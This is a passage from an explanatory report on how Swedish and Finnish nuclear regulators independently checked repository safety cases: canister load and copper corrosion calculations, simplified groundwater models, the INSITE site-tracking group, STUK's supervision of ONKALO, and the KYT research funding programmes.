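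SSM applied the same approach to other parts of the safety case. Several groups independently modelled how heat from the fuel would warm the rock, and SSM's *Rock mechanics thermal properties and thermal modelling of the rock* (2015) compares their results with SKB's. For groundwater flow, SSM also commissioned a review of SKB's quality control of its modelling, described in *QA in SKB's groundwater flow modelling* (2014). Such a review takes less work than building a rival model, but a model with good quality control can still be wrong if it is based on a mistaken idea about the rock.

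Reproducing the dose calculations had a similar limitation. Pensado and Mohanty did not assess whether SKB's data and assumptions were adequate, and Penfold had to accept SKB's water flows and canister failure times as the output of a "black box". If SKB had badly underestimated the number of failures, both teams could still have matched its incorrect doses. Pensado and Mohanty therefore advised SSM to check next how many canisters might fail, and when. Reviewers can check parts of that question by hand.

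### The pressure on a canister

Once the repository has filled with water, a canister has to withstand pressure from all sides, which engineers call isostatic load. Strömberg and Dverstorp give the three components that SKB added up for the worst case. Groundwater at a depth of 500 metres exerts about 5 megapascals (MPa), and the swelling clay adds 13. The third component is the weight of a future ice sheet 3 kilometres thick. With an ice density of about 900 kilograms per cubic metre, its pressure is

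$$900 \times 9.8 \times 3000 \approx 26\ \text{MPa}.$$

The total is

$$5 + 13 + 26 = 44\ \text{MPa}.$$

SKB's laboratory tests and computer models suggested that a canister would not collapse as a whole below 90 MPa, about twice this load. The load would reach 90 MPa only if the ice were about 8 kilometres thick. The margin had grown since SITE-94, when SKI estimated that ice could add up to 30 MPa and thought this approached the strength of the earlier canister design.

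SKB ruled out this kind of failure, so the failure added nothing to the calculated risk. But the figure of 90 MPa applies to the collapse of the whole canister. SKB's design requirement concerned local collapse, where one part gives way first, and the margin against local collapse was much smaller. That margin also held only for canisters that met their specifications, so SSM had to consider how reliably SKB could manufacture the canisters and find defects in them. All canisters will bear roughly the same load, so a flaw in the design could affect thousands of them at once.

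The copper shell raised problems that the sum of the three pressures does not cover. As the clay swells, it slowly presses the shell against the iron insert, and the copper has to stretch without cracking. This slow deformation is called creep. SKB planned to use copper containing a little phosphorus, which performed well in short tests. SSM's reviewers questioned whether anyone understood why the phosphorus helped, and whether the benefit would last. They also asked whether hydrogen from corrosion could make the copper brittle, and how a shell that had corroded very thin would behave under the ice.

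### How fast sulphide could eat through the copper

The corrosion failures in SR-Site begin with the clay. After an ice age, water with very little salt may reach some deposition holes. In such water, clay particles can drift away along a fracture, until part of the canister is in direct contact with flowing groundwater. Sulphide in the water then reacts with the copper. If all the sulphide that reaches the canister reacts, the copper thins at a rate of

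$$r = \frac{2QcV}{A},$$

where $Q$ is the flow of water reaching the canister, $c$ is its sulphide concentration, $V$ is the volume of one mole of copper (7.1 cubic centimetres) and $A$ is the exposed area. The 2 is there because each sulphide ion consumes two copper atoms.

Strömberg and Dverstorp report that SKB took the height of the exposed area to be the thickness of the buffer. A band 35 centimetres high around a canister one metre across has an area of about 1 square metre, or 10,000 square centimetres. Suppose that 100 litres of water a year reach it, with 0.00001 moles of sulphide per litre. These two values are round numbers for illustration, not measurements from Forsmark. The water then delivers 0.001 moles of sulphide a year, and

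$$r = \frac{2 \times 0.001 \times 7.1}{10\,000} = 1.4 \times 10^{-6}\ \text{cm per year}.$$

At that rate, sulphide takes about 3.5 million years to corrode through the 5 centimetres of copper. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

| Change from the starting values | Years to penetrate the copper |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 million |
| Copper 10 cm thick instead of 5 cm | 7.0 million |
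| Half the exposed area | 1.8 million |
| Ten times the sulphide | 350,000 |
| Ten times the water flow | 350,000 |
| Ten times the flow and ten times the sulphide | 35,000 |
| 100 times the water flow | 35,000 |

Flow and sulphide have the same effect in the formula, so the more important input is the one that varies more. In SITE-94, flow in the rock near the canisters varied about a hundredfold between deposition holes. The exposed area can hardly vary that much, and doubling the thickness of the copper only doubles the time. Flow is therefore the main reason why one canister would fail long before its neighbour. SKB similarly found that avoiding deposition holes with high flow would reduce the risk much more than using thicker copper.

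Sulphide could matter more than flow if microbes produced a lot of it. SITE-94's lifetimes of 10 million and 10,000 years differ by a factor of 1,000, as the formula predicts for 1,000 times as much sulphide. SKB assumed the concentrations it had measured at Forsmark would persist far into the future, so SSM asked for more information about microbes. Their location mattered because sulphide produced in the surrounding rock might react with dissolved iron before it reached a canister, whereas sulphide produced at the copper surface would corrode it directly.

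The formula also assumes that the copper corrodes evenly, but a narrow pit could penetrate the shell while consuming far less copper. The calculation leaves out the disputed possibility that copper corrodes in oxygen-free water without sulphide.

### Simpler models of groundwater flow

Because so much depends on groundwater flow, SSM needed a way to test SKB's models of it, which were among the hardest parts of SR-Site to check. Nobody can map every fracture in the rock, so SKB generated networks of fractures with the same statistical properties as those it had observed and calculated how water would move through them. Each step required assumptions that were hard for an outsider to follow.

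In *Simplified representative models for long-term flow and advective transport*, Geier, Lindgren and Tsang (2018) offered a much simpler check, which Lindgren had worked on at SSM. They kept the features of SKB's site description that matter over thousands of years and simplified the rest. The model follows water from the surface down to the repository and back up through a chain of segments, some in major fracture zones and some in the less fractured rock between them. It represents each segment as one or more one-dimensional channels, and a difference in water pressure drives the flow. A reviewer can do the calculations in a spreadsheet.

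The model gives the flow around a deposition hole, the travel time to the surface and a quantity called transport resistance, which measures how much opportunity the rock has to hold back radionuclides. If water spends time $t_i$ in segment $i$, where the fractures have an opening of width $b_i$, the transport resistance is

$$F = \sum_i \frac{2t_i}{b_i}.$$

Water in a narrow fracture touches more rock relative to its volume, so a reviewer who compared only travel times would miss differences in resistance. For example, ten years in a fracture 0.1 millimetres wide gives a resistance of 200,000 years per metre, while ten years in a fracture 1 millimetre wide gives 20,000.

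Dverstorp and others had tried a cruder version of the method on eight Swedish sites in 1996. Their ranges enclosed the results of more complex models, but the ranges were so wide that this was not a very demanding test. Geier and colleagues narrowed the ranges and applied the method to the planned spent fuel repository at Forsmark and to the extension of the nearby repository for less radioactive waste. In both cases their results were similar to those of SKB's much more complex models. They could also examine uncertainties that would have been difficult or expensive to explore with SKB's models.

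This makes a serious calculation error in SKB's models less likely, but it is little help in finding errors in the site description, because both sets of models rely on it. If SKB had missed an important fracture zone, the simplified models would probably have left it out too. SKB had concentrated some of its pumping tests on the larger fracture zones, so the tests provided less information about the rock in between, where most canisters would stand. The simplified models also leave out details needed to match short field experiments. They mainly calculate when most of the radionuclides arrive, so they are less suited to studying the small amounts that arrive much later.

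### Modelling for STUK

STUK also turned to consultants for help with modelling. According to Penfold, these consultants have used AMBER in reviews for both STUK and the Swedish regulators. Three months before Posiva applied to build the repository, STUK published *Assessment of site-scale hydrogeological modelling possibilities in crystalline hard rock* (Geier 2012), a survey of groundwater modelling. The survey was meant to prepare STUK for questions likely to arise in the review, including how much evidence would be enough to show that little water flows around the canisters.

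Geier found that no single program could handle heat, water, rock movement and chemistry together in fractured rock, so every developer had to combine several simplified models. The models had become more realistic, but they took so much computing power that it was harder to run them many times to explore the uncertainties. He also expected future improvements to depend partly on proprietary software, which a regulator might find difficult to inspect.

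Geier also warned that a developer might refine one model so far that reviewers would dismiss reasonable alternatives only because nobody had spent as much money on them. Regulators can reduce this risk by paying for alternatives themselves, as SKI did in SITE-94. But better modelling cannot make up for missing measurements, and Geier considered both the data and the theory weak for groundwater under permafrost and ice sheets.

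## Following the developers' work for years before the application

Only the developers could take extensive measurements at the two sites. SKB drilled the boreholes at Forsmark, and Posiva dug the tunnels at Olkiluoto. Neither regulator could have repeated that work after an application arrived, so both followed it as it happened.

The regulators first followed the developers' work by reviewing their plans. SKB has published a research programme every three years since 1986, as Anderberg explains. The Swedish regulator reviews it and makes recommendations to the government, which approves or rejects its general direction. STUK also reviews a programme from Posiva every three years. *The early stages of implementing geological disposal* (Hartley, Roberts and colleagues, 2017), written for the UK's Environment Agency, compared several countries and found that most developers produce such plans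 every three to five years.

A regulator can learn from a plan what the developer intends to do, but not whether a field crew takes uncontaminated water samples or measures rock stress correctly. To check that, SKI needed people who would examine the work itself.

### Why SKI set up INSITE

In 2002 SKB began detailed investigations of two areas on the Swedish coast, Forsmark and Simpevarp. The Simpevarp area included Laxemar, which was the only alternative to Forsmark from 2005. SKB planned about five years of fieldwork, and SKI expected an application around 2007. *INSITE Summary Report* (Chapman, Bath and colleagues, 2010) explains that SKI did not want to wait for the application, because SKB was going to produce so much information that SKI thought it would be very difficult to learn about the sites afterwards and still advise the government within a reasonable time.

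SKI also wanted to find gaps while SKB could still fill them. Some data from deep boreholes cannot be collected later, so a misunderstanding found only during the licensing review might have been hard to correct. And SKI wanted some influence over SKB, to make sure SKB used suitable techniques and managed its data properly.

In February 2002 SKI set up INSITE (Independent Site Investigation Tracking and Evaluation), a group of six earth scientists chaired by Neil Chapman. Adrian Bath covered groundwater chemistry, Joel Geier groundwater flow, Ove Stephansson rock engineering and Sven Tirén geology, while Chin-Fu Tsang dealt with the links to safety assessment. The six members also wrote the summary report, so most of the evidence about how well INSITE worked comes from them.

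Under its terms of reference, INSITE commented on the scope of SKB's investigations, the techniques, the quality and amount of data, and the models SKB built from the data. It also told SKI which tools SKI would need to evaluate the data and suggested questions for SKI to ask. Members could contact SKB formally only through SKI. They could answer questions from outsiders if they made clear that the views were their own.

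None of this had legal force. SKB had not yet applied for anything, so the only official channel was a series of consultation meetings between SKI and SKB, which INSITE did not attend. No regulation required SKB to open its work to INSITE, though SKB had good reasons to cooperate with the people who would advise on its application.

### Meetings, field reviews and expert discussions

INSITE met 16 times, two or three times in most years. The meetings usually lasted two or three days, and SKI staff attended. Most meetings were held alongside a full day with SKB, which presented new results from one site in depth and gave a short update on the other. Members agreed beforehand what they hoped to find out, and afterwards analysed what they had heard and gave SKI a written commentary.

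Between meetings they used SKB's site database and its weekly and monthly progress reports. In the first years they read everything, including method descriptions and raw data reports, to understand how SKB's contractors worked and how this could affect the measurements.

In seven field technical reviews between 2003 and 2006, INSITE members also visited SKB's crews and laboratories to examine how they sampled groundwater, mapped fractures and measured the rock's stress, strength and thermal properties. INSITE called the first reviews "audits", which caused confusion because SKB was introducing a quality system with its own formal audits. Later, reviewers sent SKB a draft so that it could correct misunderstandings, and SKI settled in advance how SKB should respond. Chapman and colleagues considered the reviews one of their most successful methods, because members could find the cause of a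 problem together with the scientists and technicians doing the work.

The regulators and SKB also arranged one-day expert meetings, each on a single subject such as groundwater chemistry or repository design. INSITE members attended 21 of them between April 2004 and May 2009, along with SKB's contractors and other specialists. The aim was for each side to learn what the other's experts thought, and the participants did not have to agree. The meetings cleared up several misunderstandings, and INSITE later thought it would have been useful to start them earlier.

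When SKB approached a question differently from INSITE, or did not look at it at all, SKI could commission research. One study examined how vertical boreholes bias models of a fracture network. A vertical hole seldom crosses a steep fracture, so a model based on such holes can contain too few steep fractures. Other projects produced an independent database of groundwater chemistry and new ways of interpreting SKB's tests.

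### What it meant to close an issue

By its second meeting, in November 2002, INSITE needed a way to keep track of its concerns, so it listed 18 category A issues, which required either an early answer or constant attention, and 12 less urgent category B issues. SKB replied to category A issues in writing, and INSITE added its response to the same document, which it revised after every meeting. Some issues went back and forth six times. By March 2006 the list was 118 pages long and covered 49 category A issues, 21 of which were still open.

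SKB then had perhaps one full season of fieldwork left. In October 2006 INSITE merged the remaining issues into 20 broader ones, later 22, which often involved several disciplines. Its members now knew the sites well enough to see connections between problems that had once looked separate.

By December 2008 INSITE had closed all 22 issues. It closed an issue when it adequately understood SKB's approach, its reasoning and the position SKB was likely to take at the end of the investigations, even if the problem was unsolved or INSITE still disagreed with SKB. INSITE expected SSM to return to many of the issues during the licensing review, so it turned them into questions and noted which of SKB's coming reports each question applied to. One question was whether there was any direct evidence of fast routes from the repository's depth to the surface.

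The list had no official standing. SKI could take an unresolved issue to a consultation meeting with SKB, and only the record of that meeting counted as a formal position or agreement.

### Disputes over models, field tests and rock stress

INSITE's longest argument with SKB was about how many models of a site to build. SKB tended to develop one main model and attach uncertainties to its individual parts. INSITE wanted several complete models, each consistent with the measurements, because different ideas of how the fractures connect would require different boreholes and tests. INSITE raised the issue in 2001, before fieldwork began, and devoted its first technical report to it in 2003.

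SKB did not answer fully until the end of 2006, too late for rival models to guide the fieldwork. It denied assuming that there was a single best model, and argued that more data leave less room for very different interpretations. It said it would carry the remaining alternatives into the safety assessment. INSITE closed the issue because it understood SKB's position, but warned SSM that the matter could end up being addressed in neither the site description nor the safety case.

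INSITE had more success with large field tests. Many of SKB's measurements covered between 10 centimetres and 2 metres of a borehole, and SKB used statistics to extrapolate to the whole site. In 2004 INSITE asked how SKB would test the extrapolation. One way is to inject a tracer, a substance that marks the water, and see where and when it reappears. SKB objected that the results can have more than one explanation, and that tracers that stick to the rock cannot be used over long distances. INSITE replied that ambiguous results were a reason to interpret the tests with several models, not to do fewer tests.

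SKB then planned tests over distances of 100 to 500 metres, and its programme of large tests prolonged the fieldwork at both sites. In the tracer tests the rock held substances back considerably more than SKB's laboratory data had suggested, a discrepancy that would probably have gone unnoticed without the tests. Stronger retention would favour safety, but SKB could not tell which processes were responsible, and some of them might not matter over thousands of years.

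They also disagreed about stress in the rock at Forsmark. High horizontal stress can make rock flake off the walls of tunnels and deposition holes, and it limits which direction the tunnels can run. SKB measured the stress by overcoring and by hydraulic methods. In overcoring, a crew drills around a small gauge and measures how the freed rock expands. Hydraulic methods use water pressure to open fractures in a borehole. SKB ran a large hydraulic campaign in 2006, but only 30 per cent of the tests gave usable results, and these showed lower stresses than overcoring did.

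SKB trusted the overcoring results and concluded that the stress was high. INSITE trusted the hydraulic results more and thought the stress was normal for the region. In this case the regulator's advisers were more optimistic about the site than the developer. They still supported SKB's decision to use both sets of results in the design, since a repository planned for high stress should also work under lower stress.

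INSITE also sided with SKB on whether an inland site would be better. A 2001 study for SKI had suggested that groundwater might take much longer to return to the surface from some inland areas. INSITE thought that fracture zones would break up such long flows, and that no feasible measurement could show whether the flows existed. It considered the idea an inappropriate basis for choosing a site.

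### Where the arrangement fell short

By August 2009 SKB had produced about 1,746 reports, or nearly 20 a month since the investigations began. About 1,360 of them mainly presented site data, and many of the others ran to several hundred pages. Within two years INSITE had realised that six people could not review them all in detail, so it concentrated on the main interpretive reports and looked at supporting documents when a question led to them. It relied on the field reviews for most of the raw data, but checked the groundwater chemistry more closely. A regulator that follows a large programme in this way reviews only a sample of the work and can miss errors in the parts it doesn't read.

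SKB was not always forthcoming. In the middle years it answered many entries on the issue list with "no comment", sometimes through several revisions. SKI eventually asked it to take the list more seriously, and SKB's later answers were full and often extremely helpful. Chapman and colleagues thought in retrospect that SKI should have formally requested complete answers from the start. SKI and SSM also failed to get a clear plan from SKB for its measurements during construction. INSITE advised SSM to make such a plan a condition of the licence, which would legally oblige SKB to produce one.

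The division of Swedish regulation caused further difficulties. SSI had set up its own group, OVERSITE, to follow the investigation of the surface environment. It was slightly smaller than INSITE and met less often. The two groups worked closely together only in 2007, when SKI and SSI reviewed SR-Can, the trial safety assessment that SKB made before SR-Site. INSITE concluded that a single group would have been more effective, because some subjects spanned both groups' work, such as the movement of water between the surface and the deeper rock. When INSITE reviewed SKB's final description of Forsmark in 2009, it found no convincing model of this movement and called the omission a significant weakness. A joint group might have pressed SKB on it earlier, though SKB could still have given it low priority.

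SKI had a third group, BRITE, for the engineered barriers. It became firmly established only in INSITE's last two years, so the regulators followed the canister and clay less systematically than the rock.

The merger of SKI and SSI in 2008 was a distraction. SKI's staff began to change in 2007, and INSITE got a new contact person there that year. According to INSITE, the damage was small because its members were by then very experienced and wanted to finish the job. A new advisory group would probably have suffered more.

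### How much time it saved

Before SKB applied, INSITE estimated that its own work would save "possibly two years" of the licensing review, because SSM could go straight to the main arguments in the application instead of first learning about the site. INSITE also expected the authorities and the government to need around two years in all, but SSM alone took nearly seven. INSITE's work may still have saved two years, but there is no review without such work to compare.

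The Land and Environment Court's opinion on the application, given in January 2018, offers some indirect evidence that INSITE's observation helped. The court accepted the Forsmark site and the rock but wanted more documentation on the canister, according to SKB's *Two statements on the spent fuel repository*. So the most serious remaining doubts were about a subject INSITE had not followed. This is not proof, because the court also accepted the clay buffer, which INSITE had not followed either, and the canister may simply have raised harder questions.

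INSITE valued the depth of knowledge it gained more than the time it saved. Its members thought nobody starting from scratch in 2009 could have understood as well how SKB had reached its conclusions, or where those conclusions were weak. This is plausible, because members had watched crews take the measurements and had seen which interpretations SKB tried and dropped, much of which would be hard to reconstruct from finished reports. Their understanding of the sites was usually about six months behind SKB's, and they did not claim to know the sites nearly as well as SKB's own teams did.

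*Workshop on Regulatory Review and Safety Assessment Issues in Repository Licensing* (Wilmot, 2011) summarises a workshop that SSM held in late 2010 to plan the licensing review. The participants recommended starting from the unresolved issues that INSITE and OVERSITE had identified, but without automatically treating each one as critical, since SKB could resolve some of them only by going underground. SSM began its review with a database of issues drawn from its earlier experience. According to Strömberg and Dverstorp, the database proved too extensive to guide the daily work, and SSM replaced it with a much smaller one.

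### STUK at the ONKALO tunnels

Finnish rules required Posiva to study the rock at the planned disposal depth before submitting its application, so in 2004 it began to excavate ONKALO, a research facility at Olkiluoto with a spiral access tunnel. Because Posiva intended to use the tunnel later as the way into the repository, STUK supervised the excavation as if ONKALO were already part of a nuclear facility.

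*Regulatory Oversight of Disposal Facility Construction and Component Fabrication* (Heinonen, Paltemaa and Hämäläinen, 2014) describes a review STUK carried out in 2003, before excavation started. With help from four international expert groups, STUK examined Posiva's design, its description of undisturbed conditions at the site and its plan for monitoring changes. The main concern was that digging could spoil the rock the repository depended on. Posiva identified four activities that needed the strictest control: letting groundwater leak into the tunnels, damaging the surrounding rock, bringing in harmful materials and drilling boreholes.

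STUK inspected the excavation work about once every two weeks. It also checked that Posiva was ready before each new phase, and examined the company's management, staff competence and quality control. Posiva had to tell STUK how it would report progress and unexpected events, so that STUK could time its inspections to the work. Unlike INSITE, which had to rely on SKB's goodwill, STUK could demand documents and withhold approvals.

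STUK also had a core group of consultants, Chapman, Bath, Geier and Stephansson, all of whom served on INSITE too. According to *The disposal site and underground construction* (Chapman, Bath and colleagues, 2015), they had advised STUK since Finland's decision in principle on the repository. They reviewed Posiva's reports for over a decade, frequently visited ONKALO with STUK's inspectors and discussed particular problems with Posiva's staff and contractors at workshops. STUK's own staff visited the laboratories, factories and workshops where Posiva carried out studies and demonstrations.

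Underground access mattered most for assessing fractures. At Forsmark, SKB had to estimate the size and number of fractures at repository depth from surface outcrops and a limited number of boreholes. INSITE considered this possibly the greatest uncertainty in the site description, and agreed with SKB that nobody could realistically reduce it before excavation. ONKALO reached the planned disposal depth in 2010, two years before Posiva applied. STUK's consultants could therefore compare Posiva's predictions with exposed rock, although a tunnel reveals only part of a large fracture.

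STUK also kept a list of safety concerns, which it updated in regular discussions with Posiva. Heinonen and colleagues report that working through individual concerns often did not improve STUK's overall understanding, and that it was sometimes unclear how a concern related to safety. Long observation naturally has this weakness, because specialists tend to notice problems in their own fields. STUK wrote its review plan to correct this.

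### The rehearsal of 2009

Following a 2003 government decision, the ministry required Posiva to submit a draft of its application documents by the end of 2009, three years before the real application. Posiva's *Interim Summary Report of the Safety Case 2009*, published in March 2010, summarised the draft safety case. STUK spent that year reviewing the drafts and prepared a draft safety evaluation.

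STUK used the exercise to test its review procedure and organisation and to find out how far Posiva had got. No licence depended on the result, so Posiva could submit unfinished work and STUK could find problems in its own methods before it had to review a licence application. In Sweden, the review of SR-Can in 2007 served a similar purpose. SKB used that assessment to try out the structure of its later safety case. SKI and SSI set up three groups of outside experts to review it, and questioned SKB at hearings after an exchange of written questions and answers.

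Some problems remained after the Finnish rehearsal. In early 2013 STUK refused to accept some of Posiva's application documents for detailed review. The most important of these concerned how Posiva had classified parts of the facility by their significance for safety. STUK's core group also found some of Posiva's design requirements still too vague, and objected to words such as "low" and "limited" because a regulator needs measurable requirements. But the group did not consider any of its concerns serious enough to prevent STUK from giving a positive opinion on construction.

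### The risk of becoming a co-designer

A regulator that comments on a developer's work for years may end up judging its own advice. INSITE's members knew this and wrote that, because they had their own opinions on how to investigate a site, they constantly had to remind themselves that the authorities were only observing. SKI kept some distance between INSITE and SKB by passing on INSITE's formal advice itself. INSITE did not endorse SKB's methods at the joint meetings, and SKB could not take its silence for agreement. SKB made the decisions and remained responsible for them.

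INSITE influenced the work, as SKI had intended. SKB ran large field tests after INSITE had argued for them, and INSITE then judged the results worthwhile. SKB's field teams also used the joint meetings to try out new ideas on the people who would later advise the regulator. Formal advice went through SKI, but this made little difference because the scientists on both sides spent whole days discussing the same data.

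Still, INSITE remained critical to the end. In late 2009 it reviewed the report meant to turn SKB's knowledge of Forsmark into guidelines for the repository's design. It found the report far from complete or consistent and said major improvements were needed. INSITE had also maintained its objections about alternative models for eight years.

Shared assumptions are harder to detect than open favouritism. INSITE's members had spent most of a decade working with SKB's chosen approach, and they praised its data gathering as remarkable within that approach. They also concluded, before seeing SR-Site, that nothing about Forsmark itself counted against a successful application. That conclusion was reasonable given what they knew, but having reached it would have made them less suitable as the site's only reviewers during licensing.

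SKB and INSITE held their last information meeting in December 2008, while SKB was deciding what position to take in its application. A few expert meetings followed in 2009, and SKB applied in March 2011. Ending the meetings before SKB applied kept INSITE from helping it refine its arguments. The change came too late to affect the investigations, which were almost finished, and it could not undo the familiarity that had developed between the two groups since 2002.

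STUK was more deeply involved. When Posiva applied in December 2012, STUK had been supervising the excavation of ONKALO for eight years and the digging was almost complete. According to Wilmot, STUK's Jussi Heinonen said at SSM's workshop that the decision in principle had in effect given Posiva a limited licence to start building the repository. If STUK had then rejected the site, Posiva would have lost a tunnel system that STUK had approved phase by phase. This would have made a refusal more awkward and far more expensive, though there is no sign that it influenced STUK's opinion.

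Passing advice through SKI and ending the meetings in 2008 kept responsibilities clear. Guarding against shared assumptions also required reviewers who had not followed the project. SSM brought in some experts it had never used before, and Strömberg and Dverstorp credit them with new ideas and perspectives.

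## Research programmes that train independent experts

Reviewers who have not worked on a project still need training in its subject. In Finland in the early 2000s, such training was difficult to get without the industry's money. The country spent about €30 million a year on nuclear energy research, and the power companies directly funded more than 80 per cent of it. These figures come from the government's reasons for changing the law in 2003, published by Eduskunta, the Finnish parliament. Since that change, the law has required the companies to help pay for national research programmes that serve the authorities. The Swedish regulators mostly commissioned studies themselves.

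### The duty in the Nuclear Energy Act

The government argued in 2003 that expertise takes a long time to build. Specialists need several years to learn the calculation methods, and somebody has to maintain and develop the computer programs. Finland had relied on voluntary contributions for this. The government thought the best approach was for the institutes to keep doing good research and for the same researchers to work on practical questions.

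A new section of Finland's Nuclear Energy Act obliged the companies responsible for nuclear waste to help finance research for the authorities' benefit. *KYT2014* (Rasilainen, Hutri and Avolahti, 2014) quotes the section's purpose, which is to give the authorities "sufficient and comprehensive nuclear engineering expertise" for comparing ways of managing the waste. Every year each company paid 0.08 per cent of its assessed liability, the estimated cost of dealing with the waste it had already produced, into the State Nuclear Waste Management Fund. The government could lower the percentage by decree, according to the text of the section on the Eduskunta website.

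In KYT2022, the waste research programme for 2019 to 2022, the fee raised about €1.9 million a year, according to KYT2022's *Research programme*. The companies' total liability was therefore about

$$\frac{€1.9\ \text{million}}{0.0008} \approx €2.4\ \text{billion}.$$

For every million euros they expected to spend on waste, they paid €800 a year for research.

Setting the fee at a fixed percentage gives researchers some protection, because a company cannot pay less when it dislikes a project, and a general cut in government spending does not reduce the fee. SKI's research budget had no such protection from the cuts of the mid-1990s.

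But the fee did not guarantee a steady income for each project. In 2016 the fund also began to support VTT's new Centre for Nuclear Safety through calls for proposals that only VTT could answer. Spending on research projects fell by 23 per cent that year (Kyllönen and Rasilainen, 2019, *KYT2018 Finnish Research Programme on Nuclear Waste Management 2015–2018*). Of the €11.6 million the fund gave the programme over four years, only about €7.5 million went to calls open to everyone.

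### From KYT to SAFER2028

Finland has run coordinated public research programmes on nuclear waste since 1989. The more recent ones were named KYT plus the year they ended (KYT2010, KYT2014, KYT2018 and KYT2022). All were small. In 2013 KYT2014 had 32 projects, totalling about 25 person-years of work. That was still nearly twice the 13 person-years that STUK and its contractors spent that year reviewing Posiva's construction application. The fund supplied €1.8 million and the research organisations added about €1 million. Half of the fund's money went to VTT, 17 per cent to Aalto University and 16 per cent to the University of Helsinki.

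Reactor safety had a separate and larger programme, SAFIR. STUK explained that an amendment that took effect in May 2021 made it possible to merge the two programmes from 2023. The merged programme, SAFER2028, runs for six years. According to VTT's *New national research programme supports safe use of nuclear energy in Finland*, its planners hoped that reactor and waste researchers would help each other, and wanted to cover subjects that had fallen between the two programmes, such as the interim storage of spent fuel.

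*SMRSiMa* (Naumer, Keto and colleagues, 2024) puts the fund's contribution to SAFER2028 at about €7.5 million a year. With the research organisations' own money, the total exceeds €10 million. VTT expected more than 150 researchers to take part, along with students writing theses. Most of SAFER2028's six research areas concern reactors or subjects common to reactors and waste, so this is not a fourfold increase in waste research funding over KYT2022. Waste research now competes with reactor research for money, much as repository reviews have competed with reactor projects for staff.

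The legal basis is changing again. In 2026 parliament approved a new Nuclear Energy Act, according to Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp* (2026). The government had proposed it to replace the 1987 Act, under which all these programmes were set up.

### Who chooses the topics

Kyllönen and Rasilainen describe how KYT2018 chose its projects. A framework programme set the main themes for four years, and each year a steering group wrote a guide to what was most needed. Research organisations sent in proposals, which three support groups assessed in detail. One group covered the clay and the canister, one covered safety assessment and innovation, and one covered social questions. The steering group used their reports to advise the ministry on how to divide the money.

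The groups judged each proposal on its relevance and usability, its links with other research, its value for training and science, the team's record, and whether the budget was realistic. Relevance mainly meant usefulness for assessing the safety of waste management.

STUK chaired the steering group. The other six members came from three ministries and from Fortum, TVO and Posiva, so the authorities had four seats and the industry three. Fennovoima, which was planning a reactor, sent an additional expert member. The companies also had people on the support groups.

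Posiva's participation is useful because the company knows which questions are still open in its own design and can tell researchers when they are about to repeat work it has already done. But it also gives the developer a say in what the regulator's future experts study. A company could favour topics that are harmless to it, and outsiders would not easily notice. STUK's chairmanship and the authorities' majority limit this risk. The results are public, so Posiva gains little by seeing them early.

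KYT excluded topics directly tied to preparing, carrying out or inspecting waste disposal. Without this rule, STUK and Posiva might have jointly steered a study of a disputed claim in Posiva's application, and STUK would then have had to judge an answer it had helped to produce. INSITE's members faced a similar problem in Sweden when they commented on SKB's fieldwork. The Finnish rule avoided this problem, but it also kept young researchers away from the documents they might one day have to review. They could study how water moves through bentonite, for example, but KYT would not pay them to check the claims about it in Posiva's application.

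An international team that evaluated KYT2018 in 2017 thought its topics were too narrow. According to Kyllönen and Rasilainen, the team found that the programme served only the authorities and had grown too separate from other Finnish research on nuclear waste. The planners of KYT2022 responded by widening the programme so that it would also benefit the companies.

People move between the organisations that the rules keep separate. Mia Ylä-Mella and later Ville Koskinen represented Fennovoima on KYT2018's steering group. By the end of 2018 Koskinen was at STUK and chaired one of the support groups, and Ylä-Mella later chaired KYT2022 for STUK, according to VTT's *Finnish nuclear safety research is renewed*. Such moves are hard to avoid when a few organisations employ nearly all the specialists, and they bring the regulator people who know how a company works.

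### Money, articles and theses in KYT2018

Kyllönen and Rasilainen published enough figures to compare each theme's cost with its output. The table gives totals for 2015 to 2018 and excludes the calls reserved for VTT.

| Theme | Money from the fund (€ thousand) | Peer-reviewed articles | Theses | Doctorates among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer and backfill | 1,605 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Canister | 1,114 | 17 | 3 | 1 |
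| Microbiology | 985 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety case methods | 254 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other safety studies | 1,782 | 20 | 19 | 6 |
| Waste management technologies | 283 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Society | 285 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Infrastructure, administration and small projects | 1,083 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7,391 | 71 | 36 | 12 |

The total comes to about €205,000 per thesis. That is only a rough guide to the cost of training, because the same money also paid for the articles, and many of the doctoral students had started under the previous programme or had other funding.

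Some research themes trained many more people than others. Canister projects produced 17 articles but only three theses, so experienced researchers presumably did most of the work. The "other safety studies", which include how radionuclides move through rock and the surface environment, received about a quarter of the money and produced more than half of all the theses.

Safety case methods did worst of the research themes, although they are the closest to what a reviewer does. In KYT2018 they received just over 3 per cent of the money and produced no theses. Rasilainen and colleagues explain that the aim in KYT2014 was a joint project to train people to compile and assess safety cases. Trainees would learn by building scenarios, running calculations and judging how uncertain the results were, much as SKI's staff had done in SITE-94.

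One likely reason is that universities expect doctoral students to publish something new, and learning to assess a safety case mostly means applying existing methods. A thesis on one mineral or one type of fracture meets that expectation much better. The programme therefore trained specialists who could review one part of a safety case, but few who had practised putting the parts together. STUK had to teach this skill itself or find it elsewhere.

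### The international evaluation of 2022

In early 2022 six experts from Finland, France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States evaluated both KYT2022 and the reactor programme, SAFIR2022. They interviewed STUK and the companies, heard presentations from the researchers and asked how each project had used its money. They found a remarkable amount of good research for modest funding (Dubois, Ek and colleagues, 2022, *SAFIR2022 Program, KYT2022 Program and SAFER2028 Draft Framework External Evaluation Report*).

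STUK and the companies valued the trained people more than the research results, which they did not necessarily see as a strong return on the money. They and the researchers believed that some projects in well-studied fields received funding mainly to keep up the supply of graduates.

Bentonite was the clearest example. One project on how the clay takes up water had run under three names since KYT2014. Dubois and colleagues thought that the most important safety questions about bentonite were largely resolved, or at least well understood, and that new work added little. Finland's geological survey (GTK), VTT and the University of Jyväskylä nevertheless began another three years of experiments on movement through bentonite in February 2026, according to GTK's *SAFER HAGEN*.

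There is a reasonable case for such projects, because Posiva will be installing bentonite until the 2120s and STUK will need people who understand it throughout. If research stopped once the main questions had answers, those people would retire without successors. But a programme that funds a subject for this reason should say so and choose the project that gives the best training. Dubois and colleagues recommended that STUK draw up an annual list of the skills it will need, in order of priority, so that the programme could compare proposals with it.

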